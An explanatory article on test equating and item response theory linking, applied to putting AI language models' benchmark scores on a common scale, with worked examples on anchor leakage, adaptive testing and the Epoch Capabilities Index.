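# Test equating and linking for comparing AI models across benchmarks

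## How can scores from two different tests be put on one scale?

Test equating is a set of statistical methods that make scores from different versions of an exam comparable. Testing programmes need it because questions leak, so they cannot keep using the same ones. People who compare AI language models face a similar problem. They test models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. But two models often have no benchmark in common, and developers revise or replace a benchmark once the best models get nearly everything on it right. Researchers have therefore borrowed these methods to compare models across benchmarks and to track AI capability over the years.

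Suppose one student scores 70% on this year's exam and another scored 60% on last year's. The first student may know more, or this year's exam may have been easier, and we can't tell which from the percentages alone. In testing, each question or task is called an item, and each version of the exam is called a test form. Forms are built to the same specification, but some or all of their items differ. The purpose of equating and linking is to separate the difficulty of the forms from the ability of the people who took them.

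### Equating and weaker kinds of linking

Linking is any method of relating scores on one test to scores on another. Equating is the strictest kind. It lets a testing programme use scores from two forms of a test interchangeably, so a university need not ask which form an applicant sat. *The biggest equating study in the world… ever* (Benton and Carroll, 2025) points out that weaker linking often uses the same arithmetic but supports a more modest interpretation, in which two linked scores may be equally hard to achieve without representing the same knowledge and skills. Tables that match scores on the two American college admissions tests, the SAT and the ACT, are of this weaker kind because the tests differ in content.

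Psychometricians (statisticians who study tests) usually set five requirements for equating. Both test forms must measure the same knowledge or skill (the same "construct"), so a geometry test can't be equated with a reading test. The forms must also be equally reliable, meaning that if someone took each form many times, their scores would vary by the same amount on both. *Scaling, Equating, and Linking* (Moses, 2025) adds that reliability should also be high, because noisy scores make the other requirements harder to meet.

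Symmetry means the conversion from form X to form Y is the reverse of the conversion from Y to X. This rules out ordinary regression. If scores on the two forms correlate at 0.8, regression predicts that someone 2 standard deviations above the mean on X will be 1.6 standard deviations above the mean on Y, and predicting back from 1.6 gives 1.28 on X, not 2.

Equity requires that test-takers at every level of ability have no reason to prefer one form over the other. Forms that differ in reliability violate this requirement. A weak candidate is more likely to pass on the less reliable form, where luck might lift her score above the pass mark, while a strong candidate is more likely to pass on the more reliable one. Population invariance requires that the conversion be the same whichever group of test-takers the analyst uses to compute it, for example men or women.

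Moses lists a sixth requirement, equal conditions of measurement, which means using the same instructions, timing, scoring and aids for both forms. For a language model, the obvious counterparts are the prompt, the tools and the computing budget. The chapter presents the whole list as aspirational, and critics have called it vague, impractical or even impossible to satisfy. Strict equity requires people of equal ability to have the same distribution of scores on both forms, including the same spread, and two different sets of questions will hardly ever produce that exactly. The list is still useful for judging how far a particular linking falls short of equating.

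### Who takes which form

In the simplest design, one group takes both forms. Any difference in average score then comes from the forms, fatigue or practice. The analyst can also correlate the two sets of scores to check whether the forms measure the same thing. If order seems likely to matter, half the group can take the forms in reverse order.

Few candidates want to sit two exams, so programmes often split one population at random and give each half a different form. In practice they hand the forms out alternately, which makes the two groups more alike than simple random sampling would. This design needs a larger sample to reach the same precision as giving every candidate both forms. The ACT uses it, and the SAT has used it since its 2016 redesign.

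Often neither design is possible because different people take the exam each year. Both groups can instead answer a shared set of questions, called anchor items. Suppose the group that took form X averaged 70% and the group that took form Y averaged 60%. If both groups averaged 65% on the anchor items, they appear equally able, and the ten-point gap comes from form Y being harder. If the first group also scored about ten points higher on the anchor items, the gap probably comes from a difference in ability. The SAT first used anchor equating in 1941. The design works only as well as the anchor items represent the two forms, and it always requires an assumption about how each group would have done on the form it did not take.

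With the data in hand, the analyst needs a conversion rule. Linear equating matches scores that lie the same number of standard deviations from the mean:

y = mean(Y) + [SD(Y) / SD(X)] × (x − mean(X))

Suppose form X has a mean of 60 and a standard deviation of 10, and form Y has a mean of 55 and a standard deviation of 12. A 70 on X is one standard deviation above the mean, so it becomes a 67 on Y. The means and standard deviations have to describe the same population on both forms, which the designs above are meant to ensure.

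Equipercentile equating matches percentile ranks instead. A score of 32 on X corresponds to a score of 37 on Y if the same share of the population scores at or below each. The method can handle a form that is harder for weak candidates and easier for strong ones, which a straight line cannot capture. Percentiles from small samples are uneven, so analysts usually smooth the score distributions first. When the two distributions have similar shapes, the straight line gives nearly the same answer.

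Anchor items can be used with either rule in two main ways. Chained equating converts X scores to anchor scores using the group that took X, then converts anchor scores to Y scores using the group that took Y. Frequency estimation reweights the groups so that their anchor scores have the same distribution, then equates as though the groups were equivalent.

### A common scale for ability and difficulty

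Linear and equipercentile equating work on total scores. Item response theory (IRT) starts from single items. It is a family of models that give the probability of a correct answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's properties. The two-parameter logistic model is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the item's difficulty and a is its discrimination. Ability and difficulty lie on one scale. When θ equals b, the probability of a correct answer is 50%. When θ is one unit higher than b, the probability is 73% if a is 1 and 88% if a is 2, so discrimination controls how steeply success rises around the difficulty point. The Rasch model is the simpler case in which every item has the same discrimination, and the three-parameter model adds a floor for lucky guesses. Psychometricians call the estimation of a and b from response data calibration.

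The attraction of these models for linking is that, if the model holds, an item's values do not depend on who answered it and a person's ability does not depend on which items she got. But this is true only up to a choice of origin and unit. Take any positive number A and any number B. Replace θ by Aθ + B, b by Ab + B, and a by a/A. The product inside the exponential becomes

(a/A) × (Aθ + B − Ab − B) = a(θ − b)

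which is what it was before. Every probability stays the same, so no amount of response data can reveal which version is the right one. Software settles the matter by convention, usually by giving the group at hand an average ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If an analyst fits two forms separately, with a different group for each, then zero means the average of the first group on one scale and the average of the second group on the other. An ability of 1.5 on both scales is no more a match than 20 degrees Celsius and 20 degrees Fahrenheit. (Whether a unit means the same amount all along the scale is a separate and harder matter.)

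### Finding the line between two scales

Anchor items supply the missing information. Call the earlier calibration "old" and the later one "new". An anchor item is the same item in both, so a given person must have the same chance of answering it correctly on either scale:

a_old(θ_old − b_old) = a_new(θ_new − b_new)

Solving for θ_old gives a straight line:

θ_old = Aθ_new + B, where A = a_new / a_old and B = b_old − A × b_new

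Difficulties are converted with the same linear formula, b_old = A × b_new + B, and discriminations are divided by A, so a_old = a_new / A. One anchor item would be enough to determine A and B if the estimates were perfect, but real estimates contain error, so analysts combine many anchor items.

The mean/sigma method uses only the anchors' difficulties. A is the ratio of their standard deviations, old over new, and B is the old mean minus A times the new mean. Suppose three anchors have difficulties of −1, 0 and 1 on the new scale and −0.7, 0.5 and 1.7 on the old. The old values are 1.2 times as spread out, so A = 1.2. The new mean is 0 and the old mean is 0.5, so B = 0.5. A test-taker with an ability of 1.5 on the new scale has an ability of 1.2 × 1.5 + 0.5 = 2.3 on the old one.

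Converting between the scales doesn't change the predictions. If the hardest anchor has a discrimination of 1.2 on the new scale, its discrimination on the old scale is 1.0. The exponent is then 1.2 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.6 on the new scale and 1.0 × (2.3 − 1.7) = 0.6 on the old, so the test-taker has a 65% chance of answering correctly on either scale.

Real anchors do not fall exactly on a line as these do. If the hardest of the three items had come out at 2.3 on the old scale instead of 1.7, A would rise to 1.51 and B to 0.7, and the same test-taker's score would rise by more than half a unit, to almost 3.0. Such a discrepancy might come from estimation error, which is common for items that nearly everyone or nearly no one answers correctly, or the item might really have changed, as happens when a benchmark question leaks into an AI model's training data.

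The Haebara and Stocking-Lord methods reduce the effect of estimation error by comparing whole curves of success probability against ability. This helps because two items can have quite different estimates of a and b and still give nearly the same probabilities over the test-takers' range of ability. For each anchor item, the Haebara method squares the gap between the curve from the old calibration and the transformed curve from the new one. It then chooses A and B to minimise the sum of these squares over all the anchor items and a range of abilities. The Stocking-Lord method first adds the anchor items' curves together within each calibration, which gives the expected score on the anchor set at each ability, and then minimises the squared gap between the two totals. Errors in opposite directions on different items can therefore cancel under Stocking-Lord but not under Haebara.

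An analyst can also avoid finding A and B by using concurrent calibration, which fits both groups' responses together and treats the items a group never saw as missing data. Because both groups answered the anchor items, all the estimates share one origin and one unit. When new data arrive, however, each new fit re-estimates every item and every test-taker, so old scores shift slightly. Fixed parameter calibration keeps published scores unchanged by holding the anchor items at their earlier values and estimating only the new items' parameters. The fixed values already determine the origin and unit, so the fit must estimate the new group's average and spread rather than force them to 0 and 1. Any error in the old anchor values passes into the new items' values. Testing programmes that keep a large bank of calibrated items work in a similar way. Each new form combines anchor items from the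 bank with new items, which then join the bank.

Most of this is covered in the standard textbook, Michael Kolen and Robert Brennan's *Test Equating, Scaling, and Linking*. The book brought the data designs, the traditional methods based on total scores and the IRT methods into one framework, and later work relies on it heavily. It is less helpful for choosing a method. Benton and Carroll counted at least nine methods in its contents pages, most with several variants, and found general guidance in the book but no clear recommendation.

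### How the methods perform on real exams

Researchers usually test a new equating method on simulated data or on one or two real datasets, and compare it with only a few others. Benton and Carroll, of Cambridge University Press & Assessment, ran a much larger comparison of 69 techniques in 60 scenarios, using data from 1,000 real exams with at least 5,000 candidates each. They randomly split each exam's items into two artificial forms with some anchor items in common. Because every candidate had answered every item, they could equate the two forms on the full data and treat the result as the truth. They then drew small samples, hid half of the answers, and measured how far each technique's conversion differed from the full-data result, as a percentage of the maximum mark.

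The scenarios varied the number of test-takers per form (50 to 2,000), the share of each form made up of anchors (18% to 40%) and the gap in ability between the groups. To create the largest gap, about 0.8 of a standard deviation, the researchers split test-takers by whether they had answered one item correctly, then discarded that item. The table gives the best technique and its average error when anchors made up a quarter of each form.

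| Test-takers per form | Random groups | Medium ability gap | Large ability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Odds-transform, 2.1% | Odds-transform, 2.6% | Rasch partial credit, 2.9% |
| 100 | Odds-transform, 1.7% | Rasch partial credit, 2.1% | Rasch partial credit, 2.5% |
| 500 | Smoothed frequency estimation, 0.9% | Generalised partial credit, 1.2% | Generalised partial credit, 1.7% |
| 2,000 | Smoothed frequency estimation, 0.4% | Generalised partial credit, 0.8% | Generalised partial credit, 1.4% |

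Odds-transform equating, which the two researchers devised for the study, uses a simple curve that sends zero to zero, the maximum to the maximum and the mean to the mean. The partial credit models are IRT models for items worth several marks. The Rasch version assumes that all items have equal discrimination, and the generalised version estimates discrimination for each item. Estimating it helps once there are about 500 test-takers. With 50 or 100, the more complex models sometimes gave badly wrong results, probably because the fitting procedure failed to converge.

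A difference in ability between the groups added more error than a small sample did, at least for some of the traditional methods. With the shortest anchor and random groups, unsmoothed frequency estimation had a median error of 3.5% at 50 test-takers per form and 0.5% at 2,000. With the large ability gap, the error fell only from 8.1% to 6.5%, because more data cannot remove bias. A short anchor is a noisy measure of ability, and methods that treat anchor scores as exact correct for only part of the gap between the groups. Lengthening the anchor to 40% of the form cut the error at 2,000 test-takers from 6.5% to 3.3%. IRT methods showed much less of this bias.

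Concurrent calibration linked IRT scales slightly more accurately than the Stocking-Lord and Haebara methods. For the Rasch model, it beat both in every scenario. For the generalised partial credit model with 2,000 test-takers and a large ability gap, the average error was 1.40% with concurrent calibration and 1.41% with Stocking-Lord, a difference too small to notice in practice. Haebara did slightly worse than Stocking-Lord throughout.

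Most of the sensible methods gave similar results. For each of 47 of the 69 techniques, Benton and Carroll found at least one other technique that had a lower average error in all 60 scenarios, though not the same one for all 47. There is little reason to choose those 47, but many of them were only slightly worse. Leaving scores unadjusted was a mistake, because 38 techniques did better in every scenario. Benton and Carroll suggest the Rasch partial credit model, preferably with concurrent calibration, as a good default. They also found that IRT equating still worked well when the model fitted the data worse than the usual guidelines allow.

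Two features of the study limit how far its figures apply to AI benchmarks. Many benchmarks are purely multiple choice, but none of the exams was, so the three-parameter model, which allows for guessing, may not perform as poorly on benchmarks as it did in the study. Both artificial forms also came from one exam that the candidates sat on one occasion, so an anchor item could not leak, or become easier for one group than for the other, between the two forms. The errors of one or two per cent therefore include only the error that the statistical methods add when the anchors are sound.

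## Can shared questions keep scores comparable when a benchmark changes?

Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. The first version averaged each model's scores on six benchmarks. Models improved until those benchmarks were too easy, so the second version used a harder set. Federiakin (2025) argued in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* that this change made scores on the two versions impossible to compare.

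Federiakin proposed using tasks that appear in both versions as anchors, but he did not carry out the link. His candidates came from BIG-bench, a large collection of varied tasks for language models, which he described as partly comparable across the two versions. Linking might have been harder than he suggested. His own list of the benchmarks shows 23 BIG-bench tasks in version 2 but not in version 1, and no other benchmark appears in both. The closest is MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. But version 2 used MMLU-Pro, a revision with ten answer options per question, and a question with new answer options is no longer the same item. Without shared items, an analyst would have to link the versions through models tested on both.

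### Adding datasets one at a time

Anchors are easier to plan before a benchmark changes than to find afterwards. *Growing Pains* (Habba, Itzhak and colleagues, 2026) uses fixed parameter calibration in a system designed for a growing collection of datasets.

The researchers start with one dataset and a group of reference AI models that have answered every item in it. They fit a version of the two-parameter IRT model in which each AI model has several abilities instead of one, and each item has a separate discrimination for each ability. They then cluster items with similar fitted values and keep the most typical item from each cluster as an anchor.

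When a second dataset is added, the researchers estimate its items' values from the reference models' answers while keeping the values of the first dataset's anchors fixed. They then choose anchors from the second dataset in the same way, fix their values too, and do the same for the third. A new model needs to answer only the anchors. The researchers estimate its abilities from those answers and use the fitted curves to predict its score on every question in the collection.

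When the researchers instead picked the items with the highest discrimination, prediction errors rose substantially because those items clustered in one part of the scale and provided little information about models elsewhere on it.

Habba and colleagues tested the system on two collections. One had 395 models and the six datasets from the first version of the Leaderboard. The other had 428 models and the 57 MMLU subjects, each treated as a separate dataset. With 100 anchors per dataset, predictions of a model's accuracy on a newly added dataset were off by 2 to 3 percentage points on average, and the error did not build up as the chain of datasets lengthened.

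The table gives the rank correlation between the models' predicted order and their order on the full datasets, where 1 means the same order. Random sampling averages a model's scores on randomly chosen questions from the new dataset.

| Collection | Anchors per dataset | Random sampling | Concurrent calibration | Fixed parameter calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard | 25 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
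| Leaderboard | 100 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Leaderboard | 200 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| MMLU | 10 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| MMLU | 25 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| MMLU | 50 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| MMLU | 100 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Fixing the old anchors is almost as accurate as refitting everything, and it keeps the work per update constant. The advantage over random sampling is clear with few anchors but mostly disappears with many, and on MMLU random sampling was slightly ahead at 25 and 50. The 0.98 in the last row is less impressive than it looks because 100 anchors per subject make up about two fifths of all MMLU questions, and every question in some subjects. On the Leaderboard, 100 anchors per benchmark are a much smaller share, from 0.7% of MMLU to 12% of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions.

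The system also needs enough reference models. On the Leaderboard, predictions were unstable with 25 models and became reliable at around 100. On MMLU, 25 were enough, perhaps because the subjects are all parts of one test and share a format.

The experiment is easier than the real problem because the researchers simulated the arrival of new datasets by adding existing ones in random order. In practice, newer datasets tend to be harder, and the models tested on them tend to be better. Every new model may then get an anchor from an early dataset right, so it can no longer show which of them is stronger.

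Predicting accuracy is also a weaker test than checking the equating directly. The system predicts a model's score on a new dataset from the model's answers to anchors in that same dataset. A good prediction therefore shows that 100 well-chosen questions can represent the rest of that dataset, which could be true even if the link to earlier datasets were poor. A stricter test would estimate a model's ability once from the old anchors and once from the new ones, and check whether the two estimates agree.

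### Linking through the models

AI models don't get tired or bored, so they can often answer every question, and then the models can serve as the link instead of anchor items. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach in ATLAS, a system designed to shorten tests by choosing each question according to how the model has done so far. On HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, ATLAS needed an average of 41 questions from a bank of 5,600 to estimate a model's ability.

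To choose questions well, ATLAS needs the difficulty, discrimination and guessing floor of every item in the bank. Fitting all 5,600 items at once would take too much computation, so the researchers split them into 50 subsets and calibrated each one separately. This produced 50 scales, each with its own origin and unit. The same 3,467 models had answered every subset, so any difference between scales in the average or spread of their estimated abilities must come from the scales themselves. The researchers used the mean/sigma method to match the averages and spreads, then applied the same conversion to the items.

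This is the simplest design from educational testing, in which one group takes every form. But it requires running the same models on both the old and the new questions, which becomes impossible once a developer withdraws a model. *Growing Pains* requires this only for its reference models.

Li and colleagues also checked whether item values estimated from older models still worked for newer ones. They calibrated ARC, a set of school science questions, on 2,998 models released before May 2024 and tested 322 later ones. They measured error as the gap between a model's estimated ability on the short test and on the full item bank. At the strictest precision setting, the average error was 0.126 for the later models, compared with 0.084 when they split the models at random. When they held out a whole family of models with an unusual architecture, the error rose only to 0.091. The item values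 transferred less well to newer models than to differently built ones, which is a concern for anchors meant to last for years.

### How leaked anchors bias a link

An anchor question that has leaked into the newer models' training data makes those models look better than they are, and the error affects every score that depends on the link.

Suppose an analyst uses ten anchors to link a new group of models to an old scale. For simplicity, assume every item has a discrimination of 1, so the two scales have the same unit and differ only in their origin. The analyst then needs one number, B, which is the anchors' average difficulty on the old scale minus their average difficulty on the new one. Suppose the new models are 1 unit better on average. Each scale puts zero at its own group's average, so every sound anchor has a difficulty 1 unit lower on the new scale, and B equals 1, the true difference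 between the groups.

Now let two of the ten anchors leak, so that they look a further 3 units easier to the new models. (The unit is called a logit. For a question that a model had a 50% chance of getting right, 3 logits raise the chance to 95%.) Eight anchors now differ by 1 and two differ by 4:

B = (8 × 1 + 2 × 4) / 10 = 1.6

Every new model's score on the old scale is 0.6 logits too high, even if the model never saw the leaked questions. On an item where a model's true chance is 50%, the extra 0.6 logits raises the predicted chance to 65%. A longer anchor doesn't help if the same share of it has leaked, since 20 leaked items out of 100 give the same 0.6. The order of the new models doesn't change, because their scores all rise by the same amount. But the apparent progress from the old group to the new one is 1.6 logits instead of 1.

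### Screening the anchors

Psychometricians call this kind of fault differential item functioning. It occurs when an item is easier for one group than for another of equal ability. The groups compared must be equal in ability because a more able group will find almost every item easier.

One common test uses each test-taker's estimated ability and group to predict whether they answered a given item correctly. If group membership improves the prediction beyond what ability alone provides, the analyst flags the item. Flagged items may already have distorted the ability estimates, so the analyst removes them, estimates ability again and repeats the test. This process is called purifying the anchor.

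Jewsbury, Nydick and colleagues (2026) describe a similar method for the Duolingo English Test, a large testing programme, in *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks*. They first fit a rough mean/sigma link, then drop the tenth of the anchors farthest from it and refit the link, up to five times. In the ten-anchor example, the rough link has B at 1.6, so the sound anchors are 0.6 away from it and the leaked ones are 2.4 away. Dropping one leaked anchor lowers B to 1.33, and dropping the other lowers it to 1.

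Their final link uses a form of the Haebara method that gives large discrepancies less weight than squaring them would. Jewsbury and colleagues point out that anchors need to be stable only as a set, so an item that has become easier can be offset by one that has become harder. Leaks don't offset one another, because they only make items easier. If most of the anchors had leaked, the screen would remove the ones that hadn't.

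Duolingo also has hundreds of thousands of test-takers in each quarterly calibration, and it knows which quarter each of them belongs to. Analysts usually don't know which AI models saw which questions. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (Xiao and Cheng, 2026) uses release dates instead, treating a model as exposed if it came out after the benchmark did. In a dataset of 12 models, 9 of the 11 benchmarks had no unexposed models. A larger dataset of 69 models had only a handful of unexposed ones, all old and weak, so there were no exposed models of similar ability to compare them with. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the sign of the estimated exposure effect depended on how the researchers averaged the items.

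They avoided this problem by comparing two wordings of the same question. A model that memorised the original should do worse on a paraphrase, while a model that has the skill should do about equally well on both. Paraphrases can be harder for every model, as they were on HellaSwag, so the researchers subtracted the gap they found in a model that had not memorised the originals.

They tested the method on models that other researchers had deliberately trained on test questions. Those models gained about 19 percentage points on the original wording relative to the paraphrase, while models trained only on legitimate material gained nothing. The comparison did not detect models trained on the paraphrases themselves, but adding a third set of newly written questions did.

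Among 47 public models, all from 2024 or earlier, the rank correlation between scores on the original and paraphrased questions was 0.997, and no model moved more than three places. Xiao and Cheng conclude that leakage was mostly uniform across these models, so it raised their scores but hardly changed their ranking.

That result is reassuring for a leaderboard whose models all answer the same questions, but much less so for a link between old and new models. The error of 0.6 above came from leakage that affected all the new models equally and none of the old ones, and a rank correlation among the new models cannot detect such leakage. An analyst could use the paraphrase comparison to screen anchors one at a time, but would have to write and check a second version of each.

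### How stable items are when a benchmark is translated

Items can change for reasons other than leakage. Translation is a useful test case because the translator tries to keep every question the same. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) gave about 100 models school maths problems in 11 languages and a selection of MMLU questions in 7. They fitted separate IRT models for each language and compared the results.

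Difficulty was the most stable property across languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the languages' rankings of the maths problems was 0.54 for difficulty, 0.41 for the guessing floor and 0.19 for discrimination. This is a reason to prefer links that depend mainly on difficulties, at least when discriminations are estimated from only about 100 models.

Even the difficulties shifted considerably. For each language, the researchers used the quarter of items whose difficulty rank varied least across languages as anchors to put that language on the same scale as English, then tested the remaining items for differential functioning. On average, 48.3% of the maths problems and 31.8% of the MMLU questions were significantly easier or harder than in English, after allowing for the language's overall difficulty. Across all tested items, the average shift was 1.1 logits for maths and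 1.5 for MMLU. Swahili had the highest share of items that shifted significantly on MMLU, at 69%, and tied with Telugu for the highest on maths, at 63%.

These percentages somewhat overstate the problem for a whole benchmark, because they leave out the quarter of items that looked most stable. Dhar and colleagues also tested only models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, and stronger models may be less sensitive to the language of a question. Still, if someone revises a benchmark and keeps a third of the old questions as anchors, some of those anchors may behave differently than before, particularly if the wording, the answer format or the prompt has changed.

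### Too few models, unevenly spread

All of these methods depend on good estimates of the questions' properties, and those estimates come from the answers models give. School exams have many candidates and few questions, but AI benchmarks often have tens of thousands of questions and only tens or hundreds of models, as *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (2026) points out. In simulations, *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* (2026) found that adding questions improved the estimates of the models' abilities but did little for the estimates of the questions' properties, which required more models to improve. Benton and Carroll's study of school exams found that estimating discrimination was worthwhile only with about 500 or more test-takers, and neither collection in *Growing Pains* has that many models.

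Model families also make calibration harder. IRT software usually assumes that abilities follow a bell curve, which is a fair description of a large year group of students. AI models tend to cluster, with many variants of a few base models and sometimes a wide gap below the strongest. If hardly any models have abilities near an item's difficulty, there is little evidence about where the item's curve rises or how steeply. Li and colleagues removed the very weakest models from ATLAS's calibration partly for this reason, and they still had thousands of others.

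The broadest check so far is *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* by Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026). They took item properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks, simulated answers under three common IRT models, and tried to recover the true values with four estimation tools from recent benchmark studies. Two of the tools use classical methods, marginal maximum likelihood and Markov chain Monte Carlo. The other two use variational inference and a neural network, and are designed to handle more data.

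Across 18,000 simulated conditions, the classical methods could become too demanding to run on large benchmarks. The more scalable tools could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when abilities did not follow a bell curve. An analyst with a large benchmark and a few models whose abilities cluster together may have no dependable tool. Splitting the benchmark into subsets, as ATLAS does, makes the classical methods practical again but does not increase the number of models.

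Errors in the item estimates are especially harmful for linking. One badly estimated item among thousands has little effect on a model's total score, but the conversion between two scales may depend on a few dozen anchor items, and any error in that conversion shifts the scores of every model in the new group.

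## Can many different benchmarks be combined into one capability scale?

The methods described so far use each model's answers to individual questions, but for many benchmarks only average scores are available. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed a way to link whole benchmarks from those averages alone in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. The team came from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, and Google DeepMind, which funded the work.

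Their model treats a whole benchmark as if it were a single item:

score = σ(α(C − D))

This is the two-parameter IRT model in different notation. C is the AI model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is its slope (or discrimination) and σ is the same S-shaped logistic curve as before. The slope depends on how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. If they are about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes an AI model from failing most of them to passing most of them, so the slope is steep. A mixture of easy and hard tasks gives a shallow slope.

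Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which covered only about 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out any model with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Epoch AI had produced some of the scores itself, under consistent conditions. Others came from outside sources, whose prompts and tools could differ between models.

The researchers estimated all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by least squares, which is a form of concurrent calibration. The origin and unit of any IRT scale are arbitrary, so they gave WinoGrande, a 2019 test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. One unit is therefore the gain that takes a model from 50% to 73% on WinoGrande. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, 2.65. Choosing a different reference benchmark made little difference.

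The curves fit fairly well, explaining on average 71% of the variance in scores for benchmarks with more than 25 results and 81% for those with more than 40. When the researchers hid a tenth of the scores at a time and predicted them from the rest, the predictions had an R² of 0.86 and a typical error of about 10 percentage points. Some of this accuracy is easy to achieve, because just knowing which benchmarks are hard predicts a good deal. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% did as well as the S-curve, so the exact shape remains uncertain.

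### How two models with no shared test get compared

Suppose every slope is 1 and an easy benchmark has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 73% on it, so A's capability is 1. Model B scores 88%, so B's capability is 2. B also scores 27% on a hard benchmark, which puts B 1 unit below that benchmark's difficulty, so the difficulty is 3. Model K took only the hard benchmark and scored 73%, so K's capability is 1 unit above that difficulty, at 4.

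A and K never took the same test, so the estimated 3-unit gap between them depends entirely on B. Suppose B's true capability is 1.5, and it scored 88% on the easy benchmark instead of the expected 82% because some of the questions had leaked into its training data. Then the hard benchmark's true difficulty is 2.5, K's true capability is 3.5, and the true gap between A and K is 2.5. The capability estimates for all other models that took only the hard benchmark are also half a unit too high.

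The example also assumes that the slopes are known. If the hard benchmark had a slope of 2, B's score of 27% would imply a difficulty of 2.5, and K's score of 73% would imply a capability of 3, only 2 units above A. B's scores fit either slope equally well, so distinguishing between the slopes would require testing another model of different capability on both benchmarks.

In the real data, many models connect each pair of benchmarks, directly or through other benchmarks, so independent errors partly cancel. Shared errors, such as those from questions that leaked to most of the connecting models, do not cancel.

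Models that connect two benchmarks are most useful when they score in the middle of the range on both. With a slope of 1, a rise from 73% to 75% corresponds to 0.1 units of capability, but a rise from 97% to 99% corresponds to 1.1. A model that has nearly mastered the easy benchmark therefore gives a very noisy link. The same happens at the bottom of the curve. Ho and colleagues think they overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models had done well on them yet.

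### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI uses this equation for a regularly updated public score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It now fits the equation with a Bayesian method, which *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) justifies by its better uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models. A Bayesian fit produces many plausible sets of values instead of one best set. A model's published ECI is the average of its plausible values, and the published range runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. An analyst can estimate the probability that one model is more capable than another from the share of sets in which it has the higher value.

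Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a fit that starts with wide, flat prior distributions for capability and difficulty and ignores release dates, developers and training compute. The fit also estimates a noise level for each benchmark, so benchmarks whose results scatter widely around their curves have less influence. A model is included only if it has at least four normalised scores between 10% and 90%, which excludes models with only near-perfect or near-zero results.

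After fitting, Epoch AI rescales the scores so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 (2025) scores 150. These two scores are fixed by definition, so they have no uncertainty. The uncertainty range for any other model describes its position relative to them.

Epoch AI illustrates the slope with WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, and ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract visual puzzles. Both have a difficulty of 145.4.

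| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

ARC-AGI separates models near 145 more sharply than WeirdML does, but WeirdML can distinguish models over a range almost three times as wide.

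On 23 October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166, the same as Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra shared first place. But Lee gives Fable 5.1 a score of 164 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. A model's score can change with new results for that model or a refit of the whole index.

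Epoch AI warns that scores may shift slightly even for models whose own data have not changed. In the three-model chain, correcting B's score shifts the hard benchmark on the scale, and K with it. Scores can also shift because two models' scores are fixed. Suppose new results widen the estimated gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 10%. That gap is still 20 points by definition, so each point now represents a larger difference on the underlying scale. A model at 166 would drop to about 163, although neither its test results nor its position on the underlying scale had changed.

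Different versions of an index can also produce scores that are not directly comparable. Anthropic runs a version of the ECI on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, according to the online reference entry *Epoch AI*. Few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so Anthropic's scores cannot be compared directly with Epoch AI's.

### When one benchmark counts twice

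Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would give it about twice the weight in the fit, even though the questions and answers were the same. Suppose a model's estimated capability is 3 based on its coding score and 2 based on its maths score. If the two count equally, the combined estimate is about 2.5, but splitting the coding benchmark in two raises it to about 2.67. Fitting individual questions would avoid this, but it would exclude the many benchmarks for which only average scores are published.

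In *Balance of Benchmarks*, Lin and Lin (2026) tried to correct for duplication by giving less weight to benchmarks whose written descriptions closely resembled those of many others. They used a language model to measure the similarity. Their data were 5,371 scores that developers had reported for 354 model configurations on 148 benchmarks.

Reweighting was tested on eight benchmarks in turn by adding four exact copies of the benchmark, refitting the scale and counting how many places each model moved in the ranking. Models moved 1.95 places on average with equal weights and 0.63 with reweighting. Both shifts are small in a ranking of 354, so listing a benchmark five times seems to do little harm on average. However, one model moved 44 places even with reweighting.

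Reweighting could also make models' ranks change more. When only a quarter of the models with a score on the original benchmark also had scores on its four copies, models moved an average of 0.76 places with reweighting and 0.68 without. The original and its copies each got a fifth of the normal weight, so the benchmark had only a fifth of its normal influence on a model with a score only on the original. Lin and Lin fixed this by calculating each model's weights from the benchmarks it had results on, which reduced the average move to 0.15 places.

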